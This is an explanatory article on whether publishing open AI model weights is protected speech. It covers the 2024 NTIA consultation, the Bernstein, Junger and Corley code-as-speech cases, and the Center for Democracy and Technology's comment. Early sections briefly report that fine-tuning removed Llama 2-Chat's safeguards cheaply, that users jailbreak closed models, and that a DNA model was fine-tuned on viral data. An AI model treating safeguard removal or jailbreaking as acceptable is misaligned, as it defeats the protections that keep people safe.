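# Free speech arguments in the 2024 United States consultation on open AI model weights

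## The 2024 inquiry and the free speech rules behind the arguments

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public whether the government should support, restrict or leave alone the public release of weights for powerful AI models. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what a model outputs for a given input. Once a developer posts them online, anyone can run the model and change it. Some respondents argued that publishing weights is speech, so the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, limits what the government may do about it. Others doubted that weights deserve this protection. In its July 2024 report, the NTIA recommended no restrictions for the time being because it found too little evidence about the risks.

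### What a person can do with downloaded weights

A model is a very long calculation that combines a user's question with numbers called weights to produce an answer. The developer sets the weights by training, in which software runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs come closer to an objective the developer has chosen. People write program code by hand but not weights, which matters when lawyers compare the two. Training is the expensive part. A person who has the weights can skip it, as NTIA (2024) noted in the press release that opened the inquiry.

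Many of the most prominent models at the time were closed. Their developers kept the weights on machines they controlled and let people use the models through a website or an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. This arrangement lets a developer see what users ask and cut them off. OpenAI told the NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were abusing GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that if the hackers had had the weights, they could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the company.

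The NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that concluded the inquiry, describes what changes when a model's weights are released openly. People who download the weights can run the model on their own or rented computers without sending any data to the developer. A hospital or a bank may want this privacy, but it also makes misuse harder to spot.

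They can also modify the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it briefly on new data, such as text in a language that the original training covered poorly. They can also shrink the model, by storing the weights at lower precision or removing some of them, or merge several models into one. These changes typically take far less money, skill and computing power than training a new model.

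Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, the trained behaviors that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The NTIA cited a 2023 experiment in which Gade and colleagues removed the safety features from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while keeping its performance. Anyone who does this can then share the altered copy. Fine-tuning can add abilities too. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed the agency to Evo, a model of DNA sequences. Less than a month after its release, somebody had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that a developer's choice to leave out a dangerous ability is far from final once the weights are public.

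A developer cannot undo an open release. It can delete its own copy, and a hosting site such as Hugging Face can take the files down, but neither can delete the copies that people have already saved. Mistral AI, a French company, released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, with no single party in control. Kapoor and colleagues also wrote in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that open release is irreversible and that the developer gives up exclusive control over what people do with the model afterwards. Takedown requests may still have some effect on the largest models, because their users are more likely to depend on commercial data centres.

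Because the release of model weights can't be reversed, the surest protection against a release that could do serious harm is a rule that applies before publication. American courts, however, distrust such rules more than any others.

Closed models can also be misused. Users find prompts that bypass the safeguards, a practice called jailbreaking, and some developers let customers fine-tune closed models through an API. Many commenters therefore urged the NTIA to assess marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond what closed models and other existing technology already pose, and the agency did so. Developers also have options between fully open and fully closed release. They can give weights only to vetted researchers, release a model in stages, or attach a licence that forbids certain uses, though such licences are hard to enforce. These options matter in court because a judge reviewing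 a ban will often ask whether a less restrictive measure would have been enough.

### Section 4.6 and the request for comment

The inquiry began with Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6, on open weights, cited substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, including the removal of safeguards. It gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of the NTIA and consulting the Secretary of State, 270 days (until late July 2024) to consult the public and then send the President a report with policy and regulatory recommendations. The consultation had to cover the risks of fine-tuning and of removing safeguards, the benefits for research, including AI safety research, and possible voluntary, regulatory or international ways of managing both. President Trump rescinded the order on 20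 January 2025, after the NTIA had done the work.

Section 4.6 applied to "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (for practical purposes, weights) and a wide range of uses. They must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that they perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts to make chemical or biological weapons. A model with such an ability still counts if it has safeguards to prevent people from using it. The definition therefore depends partly on size and partly on what a model can do, and a rule based on size might face a different constitutional test from one based on ability.

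The NTIA's request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 26 February 2024. The public had thirty days to comment, until 27 March. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, repeated the Chamber's concerns about the short comment period and pointed to several associations' request for an extension.

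The request contained nine numbered questions and about forty sub-questions, most of them technical or economic. Commenters could raise a legal point under several of them. Question 6 covered "legal or business issues", though its sub-questions were about open-source policy, competition, intellectual property and incompatible licences. In question 7, the agency asked what "security, legal, or other measures" could reliably prevent wide access to a model's weights (7a), and what role the government should play in supporting or restricting their availability (7d). It also asked about the role of hosting services (7e) and whether particular people should or should not have access (7j). Question 9 was open to comments on any other issue.

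The Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, filed its comment on the last day. In it, Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, remarked that the request had no specific question about First Amendment issues and argued that the agency's report should cover them. The request mentions neither the First Amendment nor freedom of speech, though one sub-question covers how open weights might affect human rights in the United States and abroad. The NTIA did tell commenters that its questions were not exhaustive, and it invited input on relevant questions it had not asked. Chilson and Whitehair placed their speech argument under question 6. Because there was no common question about the First Amendment, commenters who raised it did not have to say which restriction they had in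 mind.

The number of people and organisations that replied is slightly unclear. NTIA (2024) announced on 5 April that it had received 332 written comments, and repeated that number in its July report. *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, published by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, gives the figure as 362. Neither body explains the difference. It may result from how Regulations.gov, the government's comment website, counts comments. A blog post, *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026), explains that anyone who attaches a file can state how many people or organisations it represents, and the site adds that number to the total of comments received. To show the effect, the bloggers entered 999,999 on an unrelated docket and saw its total rise from 310 to more than a million.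 GAO, the auditing office of Congress, has also found that some agencies do not post every duplicate comment. Either practice could produce a gap of 30, but there is no evidence that either did so here.

The speech argument seems to have played a minor part in these comments. The Open Source Initiative summarised 31 of them, from companies such as Meta and Google and from non-profits, and none of the summaries mentions the First Amendment. Each summary is only a few sentences long, so the full comments may well contain speech arguments that the summaries leave out.

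The NTIA advises the President on telecommunications and information policy and could not restrict model weights itself. Its task under section 4.6 was to write a report with recommendations. A binding restriction would have had to come from Congress or from an agency with regulatory powers, such as the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. The speech arguments made in 2024 were therefore warnings about possible future rules.

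### When the First Amendment applies

Courts decide whether a particular rule is constitutional, not whether open weights can be regulated in general. They first ask whether the First Amendment covers what the rule restricts, then which test the rule has to pass. Most of the tests come from Supreme Court cases unrelated to computers.

The First Amendment restricts only the government. If Hugging Face chooses to remove a model from its site, the developer has no First Amendment claim against the company. But if a law orders Hugging Face to remove it, the developer and Hugging Face may each have a claim against the government.

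The restricted activity must also be speech or conduct that expresses something. The Supreme Court reads this requirement broadly, and held in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989) that burning a flag at a political protest meets it. But a law aimed at ordinary conduct does not become a speech restriction merely because somebody uses words to engage in that conduct. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court gave the example of a ban on racial discrimination in hiring, which still regulates conduct even though it can force an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only".

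Software falls awkwardly between these examples because a program can be both expressive (it communicates ideas to people) and functional (it makes a machine do something). Courts first faced this problem in the 1990s, in disputes over encryption programs, and the 2024 commenters relied on those rulings.

Some speech is not protected at all, but the exceptions are narrow. Incitement is one. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish a speaker who urges others to break the law only if the speaker means to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. There is no general exception for information that a criminal might find useful. If publishing weights is speech, the danger of misuse does not by itself remove the protection, and the government has to prove that danger as part of its case for a restriction.

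### Content and the level of scrutiny

How much the government has to prove depends mainly on whether the rule is content-based. A rule is content-based if it singles out speech for its subject or its message. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), an Arizona town allowed large political signs but required signs giving directions to an event, such as a church service, to be small and short-lived. An official had to read a sign to know which limit applied, and the Court struck the rule down. A content-neutral rule applies whatever the speaker says. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Court upheld New York City's requirement that performers at a Central Park bandshell use the city's sound equipment and technician, which was meant to keep the volume down.

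It is unclear whether a rule about weights would count as content-neutral or content-based. A limit based on the number of parameters or the computing power used in training looks neutral, while a limit on models that are good at explaining how to make a pathogen looks more like a rule about a subject. The government would answer that it was regulating what the model can do, not any message. The executive order's definition mixes size and ability, so each side could cite it. In an easier case, Chilson and Whitehair argue that requiring developers to condition their models before release to answer prompts in ways the government preferred would be a content-based restriction deserving strict scrutiny.

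Courts apply strict scrutiny to most content-based rules, and few survive it. The government must show that the rule serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) concerned a law meant to protect children from sexually explicit cable channels whose pictures leaked through imperfect scrambling. The law required cable operators to scramble the signal completely or show the channels only late at night. The Court accepted that protecting children was a compelling interest but struck the law down because operators could instead block the channels for each household that asked.

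National security can change the outcome of a free speech case. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign groups designated as terrorist by the government, even when the advice was about settling disputes peacefully. The Court called for more than intermediate scrutiny but also gave considerable weight to the government's judgement about the danger. A government defending limits on weights that could help to build a weapon would surely cite the case.

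Intermediate scrutiny is milder and applies to content-neutral rules and to rules on conduct that burden expression only incidentally. The government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the rule must not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires. In the classic case, *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Court upheld David O'Brien's conviction for burning his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. The government needed the cards to run the draft, regardless of what burning one was meant to express.

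Both tests require narrow tailoring, meaning that the restriction must fit the problem, but strict scrutiny requires a closer fit. A law fails strict scrutiny if even one less restrictive alternative would work. Under intermediate scrutiny the government has some leeway, but it cannot simply choose the most convenient rule. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), for example, the Court considered a Massachusetts law that barred almost everyone from standing within 35 feet of the entrance to an abortion clinic, in order to prevent obstruction. The Court accepted that the law was content-neutral but struck it down because the state had not seriously tried narrower tools, such as prosecuting the people who blocked the doors.

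In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), a case about which channels cable companies must carry, the lead opinion required the government to show that the harms it feared were real and that its rule would materially reduce them. Commenters mostly discussed marginal risk as a matter of policy, but it also bears directly on this legal requirement. If closed models or a search engine would give a wrongdoer much the same help, a ban on open weights would reduce harm very little and so be harder to defend.

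### Licences, disclosure and the rights of readers

A prior restraint stops publication in advance rather than punishing it afterwards, and courts presume it unconstitutional. When the Nixon administration sought an order to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, the Supreme Court refused in *New York Times v. United States* (1971) because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. The presumption can be overcome, at least temporarily. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order.

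Licensing schemes raise the same suspicion. Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors before showing it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Court struck down the scheme because it lacked safeguards: the censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and carry the burden of proof there. A rule that developers obtain a federal licence before posting weights would invite comparison with Maryland's scheme, though the comparison would be weaker if the licence did not depend on content. Chicago required a permit for any event of more than fifty people in its parks. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) the Court upheld that requirement without the *Freedman* safeguards because the city was managing the use of its parks and set clear standards for refusing a permit.

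Instead of restricting publication, a government may require developers to disclose information, such as the results of safety tests. Compelled disclosure can also raise a First Amendment question, because freedom of speech includes the freedom not to speak. The standard is lenient for advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to say so, because the information was factual and uncontroversial and the duty was reasonably related to preventing deception. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court found that California probably could not make licensed pregnancy centres that opposed abortion post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. A duty to report a model's size would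 be similar to the one in *Zauderer*, but a duty to publish the developer's opinion of how dangerous its model is would be harder to justify under that case. The NTIA went on to recommend in 2024 that the government encourage audits and disclosures and, if appropriate, compel them.

The First Amendment also protects people who want to read or hear what others publish. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Post Office was holding mail from abroad that it classed as communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court struck down the practice because it burdened the addressee's rights. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights of their own. If the United States restricted access to Mistral's weights, the French company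 might therefore have no claim over what it publishes from France. An American researcher who wanted to download the weights could still bring one, but only if a court first accepted that the weights are speech.

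## The rulings on software code as speech, 1996 to 2001

Commenters who claimed First Amendment protection for weights relied mainly on three lawsuits about computer programs. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, and Peter Junger, a law professor, each sued the government over its limits on publishing encryption software. Eight film studios sued Eric Corley, a magazine publisher, for posting a program that unlocks DVDs. All three appeals courts accepted that code can be speech. But the Bernstein opinion no longer has legal force, the Junger court did not decide whether the restriction was lawful, and the Corley court upheld a ban on posting the program.

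### The licence to export encryption

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. American security agencies had long depended on deciphering foreign messages, and officials feared that good encryption would reach hostile armies, terrorists and drug smugglers. In the early 1990s the State Department therefore classed encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence. "Export" included disclosing technical data to a foreigner inside the United States.

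In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, which kept the licence requirement. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the appeals court opinion in the first of the three cases, describes the new rules. Posting encryption software online counted as export unless the person posting it took precautions against transfers abroad. Encryption software, unlike other software, was controlled even if it was publicly available or came from fundamental research. Source code needed a licence on a floppy disk but not in print. Officials judged each application only by whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy interests. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the matter to the President, who had no deadline. Rejected applicants could appeal within the department but not to a court.

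Commerce relaxed the rules in January 2000, while Bernstein's and Junger's lawsuits were pending. People could now post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they sent the department the web address or a copy. Most other encryption software in electronic form still needed a licence. The change removed much of the practical grievance behind the two lawsuits, which helps to explain why neither ended with an appellate ruling on the rules themselves. Commerce later took a similar approach to other software. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) pointed out in its 2024 comment that the department's controls on cybersecurity tools do not cover published open-source software.

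### Source code as a language

Bernstein was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to criticize the export rules. The rules controlled encryption software but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that nobody can turn back into the input. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd because, as Snuffle showed, an encryption system could be built around such a function. Snuffle's source code, the program text that people write and read, filled less than four printed pages. It left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself.

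In 1992 Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department whether it controlled the code for Snuffle, his encryption program, and a paper describing it. The department replied that Snuffle was a defence article and needed an export licence, and in October 1993 it told him that the paper was also a defence article. It disclaimed control over the paper only in June 1995, after he had sued.

In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, the government asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that source code is conduct rather than speech because its purpose is to make a computer do something. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the Northern District of California refused in April 1996. She reasoned that courts need to ask how expressive an act is only when it does not consist of words, as with flag burning. Bernstein had written Snuffle in a language, and she saw no meaningful difference for First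 Amendment purposes between a programming language and German or French. She added that recipes and do-it-yourself manuals are speech even though they are often purely functional. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that represented Bernstein, announced that no American court had ruled this way on source code before (EFF 1996).

A program called a compiler turns source code into object code, the 1s and 0s that a computer runs. Patel thought that this step merely translates the programmer's ideas and commands. She compared object code to the roll of a player piano, which directs the instrument rather than a musician but holds music that the First Amendment still protects.

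This passage is attractive to anyone defending weights, since weights are also made for a machine to use, but it carries little authority. The case before Patel involved only source code, and in a footnote she declined to decide whether low-level programming languages are speech. She was deciding whether Bernstein's claim was serious enough to proceed, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges. The comparison also fits weights imperfectly. A piano roll reproduces a piece that somebody composed, so protecting the roll protects the composer's music, but a language model's developer has not composed its answers, which vary with the question.

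### Licensing as a prior restraint

Patel ruled for Bernstein twice more. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, records that in December 1996 she found the State Department's licensing rules to be a prior restraint without adequate safeguards. Control had just passed to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein amended his complaint. Patel struck down the Commerce Department's rules too, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (N.D. Cal. 1997), and the government appealed.

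On 6 May 1999 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one. Writing for the majority, Judge Betty Fletcher first concluded that encryption source code is expression, because programmers write it for people to read and a computer cannot run it until a compiler has translated it. Cryptographers had told the court that they use source code much as mathematicians use equations, to state a method precisely enough for colleagues to test it. The government had offered no evidence to the contrary. Fletcher expressly left open whether object code would qualify, since Snuffle involved none.

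The government replied that it was regulating only what source code does, not the ideas in it. Fletcher answered that under this argument even the slightest functionality would remove all constitutional protection. She observed that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and said this should not give officials the power to license speech.

The licensing scheme was then hard to defend, because the grounds for refusing a licence were so broad that officials had effectively unlimited discretion. The rules also lacked two of the safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*, firm time limits and prompt review by a court. The government did not argue that publication would directly and immediately endanger national security, which the Supreme Court has suggested might justify a prior restraint. Fletcher did not have to decide whether the rules were content-based, because even a content-neutral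 licensing scheme can fail for lack of clear standards and safeguards. Her objections would therefore have much less force against a licensing scheme for model weights that had precise criteria, short deadlines and access to a judge.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics such as Bernstein use source code to discuss ideas, but he thought most people who obtain encryption software want to keep their messages secret. The exemption for printed code suggested to him that the government was targeting working software. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as they applied to his own work, but not ask the court to strike them down for everyone. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher's opinion, but he agreed with Nelson that source code does not earn First Amendment protection insofar as it controls a computer. Bernstein therefore won even though two of the three judges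 held that view.

Bernstein's victory lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, in a two-sentence order (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). No court has to follow a withdrawn opinion. That matters for open weights because many American AI developers are in California, where the opinion would otherwise have bound federal trial judges.

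The larger panel never ruled. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, attributes this to a settlement between Bernstein and the State Department, although by then the Commerce Department controlled the export of his software. A commenter who cites Fletcher's opinion as a binding appellate victory is therefore mistaken, though judges can still adopt its reasoning if it persuades them. Rozenshtein, a law professor who thinks weights generally fall outside the First Amendment, acknowledges that the opinion has been widely influential.

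### Protection without a verdict on the rules

Junger's appeal produced a precedent that binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that its encryption controls covered four of the five programs he had submitted. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a licence, but he would need one to export an electronic version if it contained controlled software.

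Junger sued without applying for a licence, and the district judge ruled against him, reasoning that source code is more functional than expressive. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) supported his appeal, arguing that code has its clearest claim to protection when scholars use it to communicate.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), three Sixth Circuit judges unanimously reversed the district judge's decision. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He reasoned that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He left the question of what the code can do to a later stage, when a court weighs the government's reasons for a restriction.

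For that stage he described intermediate scrutiny, including the *Turner Broadcasting* requirement that the government prove the harms it fears. Martin added that national security can outweigh the interest in protected speech.

The court left open whether the government had met this test, although a leading comment in the 2024 inquiry says it found that the government had failed. Martin wrote that the record did not resolve whether national security should prevail over the free exchange of encryption source code. He said that before applying any level of scrutiny, a court had to determine whether Junger could challenge the rules as a whole. Commerce had amended the rules after the judges heard argument, so they sent the case back to the district court to examine the new version. *Junger* is good authority that source code is protected speech, and it strongly suggests which test applies,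 but it is not an example of an export control failing that test.

### A ban on posting code that survived

In the dispute over DVDs, the courts did address the question that *Junger* left open, though under a different law. Film studios encrypted their DVDs with a system called CSS, and only licensed players had the keys. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted the keys from one of these players. Johansen wrote a program, DeCSS, apparently as a step towards playing DVDs on computers running Linux, an operating system that had no licensed player. DeCSS also let people copy a decrypted film to a hard drive and share it.

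In November Corley, who published *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, posted an article about DeCSS on the magazine's website with the program's source and object code attached. He later testified that leaving out the code would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture. The studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans distributing technology designed primarily to get round such digital locks. After a trial, Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley to stop posting DeCSS and to stop knowingly linking to sites that offered it.

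Corley appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), Judge Jon Newman took a broader view of protected code than either of the other appeals courts had. He reasoned that a novel written entirely in 1s and 0s would still be a novel, and that how easily people can understand a work is irrelevant to whether the First Amendment covers it. Undisputed evidence showed that experienced programmers often read object code. He added that instructions do not lose protection because a computer carries them out, just as a recipe is still speech even though the cook needs an oven.

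Newman held that instructions count as speech when they communicate information that a person can understand. He distinguished an earlier case, *Vartuli*, about a program that signaled to currency traders when to buy and sell. Its sellers had told customers to follow it without second-guessing, and the court had found no protected speech in that use. Newman explained that the court in *Vartuli* had considered what a programmer communicates to a computer, which is never protected, and to a user, which may not be protected, but not what one programmer communicates to another.

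Newman also answered a criticism of *Junger* by the law professor Orin Kerr. Kerr had argued that if code is speech because it conveys ideas about itself, then so is a padlock, since handing somebody a padlock is a good way to show how it works. Newman replied that code, unlike a padlock, uses a notation that people can understand. This reply works well for a program in C but less well for model weights, because people who read the numbers may learn very little about what the model does.

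After deciding that DeCSS was partly speech, Newman considered its function. A blueprint or recipe has no effect until someone understands it, makes decisions and acts, whereas a person can run a program with one click. He compared DeCSS to a skeleton key engraved with a slogan. A law may ban distribution of the key because it opens locks, regardless of the slogan. The copyright act applied to DeCSS only because of what it could make a computer do, so the restriction was content-neutral and had to pass only intermediate scrutiny.

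Newman found that the order met the test. The government had a substantial interest in preventing unauthorised access to copyrighted films. Newman acknowledged that the government could instead punish the people who gained that access, but this test does not require it to choose the least restrictive means. Corley also had not shown any narrower way to prevent the program's instant worldwide distribution. The court upheld the order even though DeCSS was already on hundreds of websites.

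Corley had also objected to the order against linking. Kaplan had allowed liability for linking only on clear and convincing evidence that the linking site's operators knew the program was on the linked site, knew it was unlawful to offer, and linked in order to spread it. The appeals court upheld this part of the order too, without deciding whether the Constitution required so demanding a test. The issue could arise again with model weights, because a government trying to stop their spread might also pursue people who only link to a download.

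Both sides in the debate over weights can therefore use *Corley*. A developer can cite it to show that the First Amendment can cover even object code, which a machine runs directly. The government can answer that Corley lost even though he had published the code as part of a news article. It can also cite the court's concern about instant, uncontrollable copying, since a developer cannot recall weights after an open release.

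But Corley's case does not show that a ban on open weights would survive. DeCSS had one function, unlocking DVDs, and the statute banned distributing technology designed primarily for such a purpose. A large language model has many lawful uses, and a ban on distributing its weights would affect all of them to prevent a few unlawful ones. A developer would therefore have a better argument than Corley had that the rule burdens substantially more speech than necessary. Corley also faced a court order after a trial, not a requirement to get an official's permission before publishing. The limits of the copyright act itself were also unsettled. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* recalls that Edward Felten, a professor who had decrypted software protecting digital music, faced a threat of liability if he presented his findings. That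 dispute produced no definitive ruling on how far the act could restrict a scholar.

### What the cases leave open for weights

None of the three appeals courts had to decide whether something people cannot usefully read can be speech. Fletcher stressed that programmers write source code for human readers, Martin that they use it to exchange ideas, and Newman that a person can understand the information in it. Weights are not written by hand, and most experts would learn almost nothing from a printout of several billion of them. A developer could still argue from *Corley* that the difficulty of reading weights is irrelevant and that researchers learn from them by analysing them with software. Patel's comparison to a piano roll would help more, because it suggests that a medium can deserve protection for what it lets people hear or read, even if only a machine can use it directly. No appeals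 court adopted that reasoning in these cases.

If weights are speech, a court must still decide how much protection they get when a rule targets what a model can do. *Junger* and *Corley* both point towards intermediate scrutiny. Newman could apply it to DeCSS fairly easily because unlocking a disc is clearly different from explaining how the lock works. That distinction is much harder to draw for a language model, whose main function is to produce text. A ban on models that can explain how to make a pathogen would target a capability, as a ban on skeleton keys does, but that capability is giving people information.

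## The Center for Democracy and Technology's argument, March 2024

CDT, a non-profit that works on digital civil liberties, filed a comment with the NTIA on 27 March 2024. The comment directly raised the question of whether people must be able to read something for it to count as speech. The last eight of its forty pages contain the fullest First Amendment argument that the NTIA's July report cites. CDT was confident that the First Amendment protects the program code that comes with an open model, but much less sure about the weights. It ranked possible government policies by how constitutionally doubtful they were, and advised the NTIA on drafting rules that might survive in court.

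Export controls were one of CDT's main worries. It cited a December 2023 talk in which Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, mentioned a team working on what to do about large language models. Two days before filing, CDT joined Mozilla and other civil society groups and academics in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. In the letter, which Rozenshtein quotes in Lawfare, they warned that export controls on publishing weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

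CDT praised Google and Meta for releasing safety guides and testing tools alongside their open models, and it wanted the government to invest in better ways to measure risk. But it distinguished between what developers should do and what the law can require them to do.

### The claim about code

CDT started from the encryption and DVD rulings. It said their conclusion about code "likely applies" to the code underlying open models and might extend to other parts of a model.

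CDT wrote that the federal appeals courts had "consistently" held code to be expressive. That overstates the support from three opinions, one of which, *Bernstein*, was withdrawn. CDT quoted a long passage from *Bernstein* in its main text but acknowledged the withdrawal only in a footnote. The other two opinions, *Junger* and *Corley*, still support the claim, and some people who want tighter controls accept it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which aims to help lawmakers write restrictions on dangerous models that courts would uphold, also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, since engineers write, read and discuss them.

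The claim has limited practical value, though. Without the weights, the code gives a user only an untrained model, so a government that fears misuse has little reason to stop people from publishing the code.

CDT also qualified its argument from the encryption cases, writing that it applies to the extent that the government is trying to prevent the expression of scientific knowledge, "whether about AI or generated by AI". The government would surely reply that it was trying to prevent attacks. A court would then have to decide how much weight to give that reason, and on that question CDT relied on a reading of *Junger* that the opinion does not support.

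According to CDT, the Sixth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to the export rules because they targeted what the code did, and found that the government had not met its burden. The court did neither, because it sent the case back before applying any test. CDT also credited the court with acknowledging that encryption could help malicious actors hide from surveillance. The opinion contains no such passage, though the court did note that encryption has long been used in military and foreign affairs.

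CDT quoted the court's requirement, taken from *Turner Broadcasting*, that the harms be "real, not merely conjectural", and added "national security" in brackets to describe them. It is unclear how strictly a court would apply a rule from a case about cable channels to a security agency's prediction about a future weapon. CDT did not discuss *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the terrorism case in which the Supreme Court deferred to the government.

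*Junger* therefore supports CDT's view that code is speech, but it does not support a prediction that security controls on code will fail intermediate scrutiny. CDT's argument is strongest against prior restraints, and Bernstein won his case on that ground.

### Two arguments about weights

CDT stated that weights are not code. It compared them to a very complex machine-readable database that records the strength of connections between tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. No person can understand the weights directly. CDT conceded that this "may prove to be an important distinction", because the earlier courts had cared that at least some computer scientists could read the code. A programmer with patience could decode even Judge Newman's imaginary novel in 1s and 0s.

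The comparison to a database is loose, because weights are multipliers in a long calculation and have no entries that a person can look up. CDT's argument would be easier to make if weights were a database. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of human-readable pharmacy records showing which drugs doctors prescribed, and it described creating and passing on information as speech.

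CDT then argued the opposite, that weights are "arguably more expressive" than encryption code even though nobody can read them. It reasoned that weights reflect the characteristics of a vast amount of human language or imagery. Users can also "read" them with inference software, the program that runs a model, to get text and pictures that may help them write, study, or do business or science. Bernstein's program, by contrast, conveyed one method of scrambling messages. CDT concluded that, viewed this way, weights are uniquely expressive and especially deserve protection.

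CDT hedged its claim that weights are expressive more than its claim about code. It later referred to "arguably, expressive weights", and assumed in its closing advice that courts would find weights expressive. It gave the NTIA an argument that a court might adopt, but did not predict that one would.

The argument from training data is the weaker of the two. The people who wrote the training text did not choose to use the weights to express anything. A book of statistics about English also reflects how millions of people write, but it is speech because its author is telling readers something. CDT did not explain what a developer tells anyone by publishing weights.

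The argument from users avoids this problem, at least at first. In a footnote, CDT supposed that the developer is not the speaker of a model's answers, because they are partly random, and that the model is not a speaker either, because it is not a person. Even then, the First Amendment might apply, because people have a right to receive information and ideas. CDT cited *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). In that paper, Lemley, Henderson and Volokh are inclined to protect AI outputs, and think users' rights to listen and to speak are probably a more important reason to do so than the rights of a program's creators.

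CDT also cited two Supreme Court cases, but they provide less support than its argument needs. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the police had found obscene films in a man's home, and the Court held that the state could not punish him merely for having them. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American academics wanted to hear Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom the government had barred from the country. The Court acknowledged their right to receive his ideas but ruled against them because the government had given a legitimate reason for keeping him out. Courts are unusually deferential to the government on immigration, so a restriction on weights might need a better reason, but the case shows that a court can recognize a right to receive ideas and still uphold a restriction on it.

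*Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs*, published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, cites *Virginia Pharmacy* (1976), in which the Court protected the advertising of prescription drug prices because the public had an interest in knowing them. But the Court also wrote that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker", and the pharmacists were willing. There were human speakers in *Stanley* and *Mandel* too, namely the filmmakers and Mandel himself. If an AI model's answer is nobody's speech, as Salib (2024) contends, a user may have no right to receive it. AEI replies that the law has never required a human being to generate expression at the moment of utterance, only that the expression communicate something.

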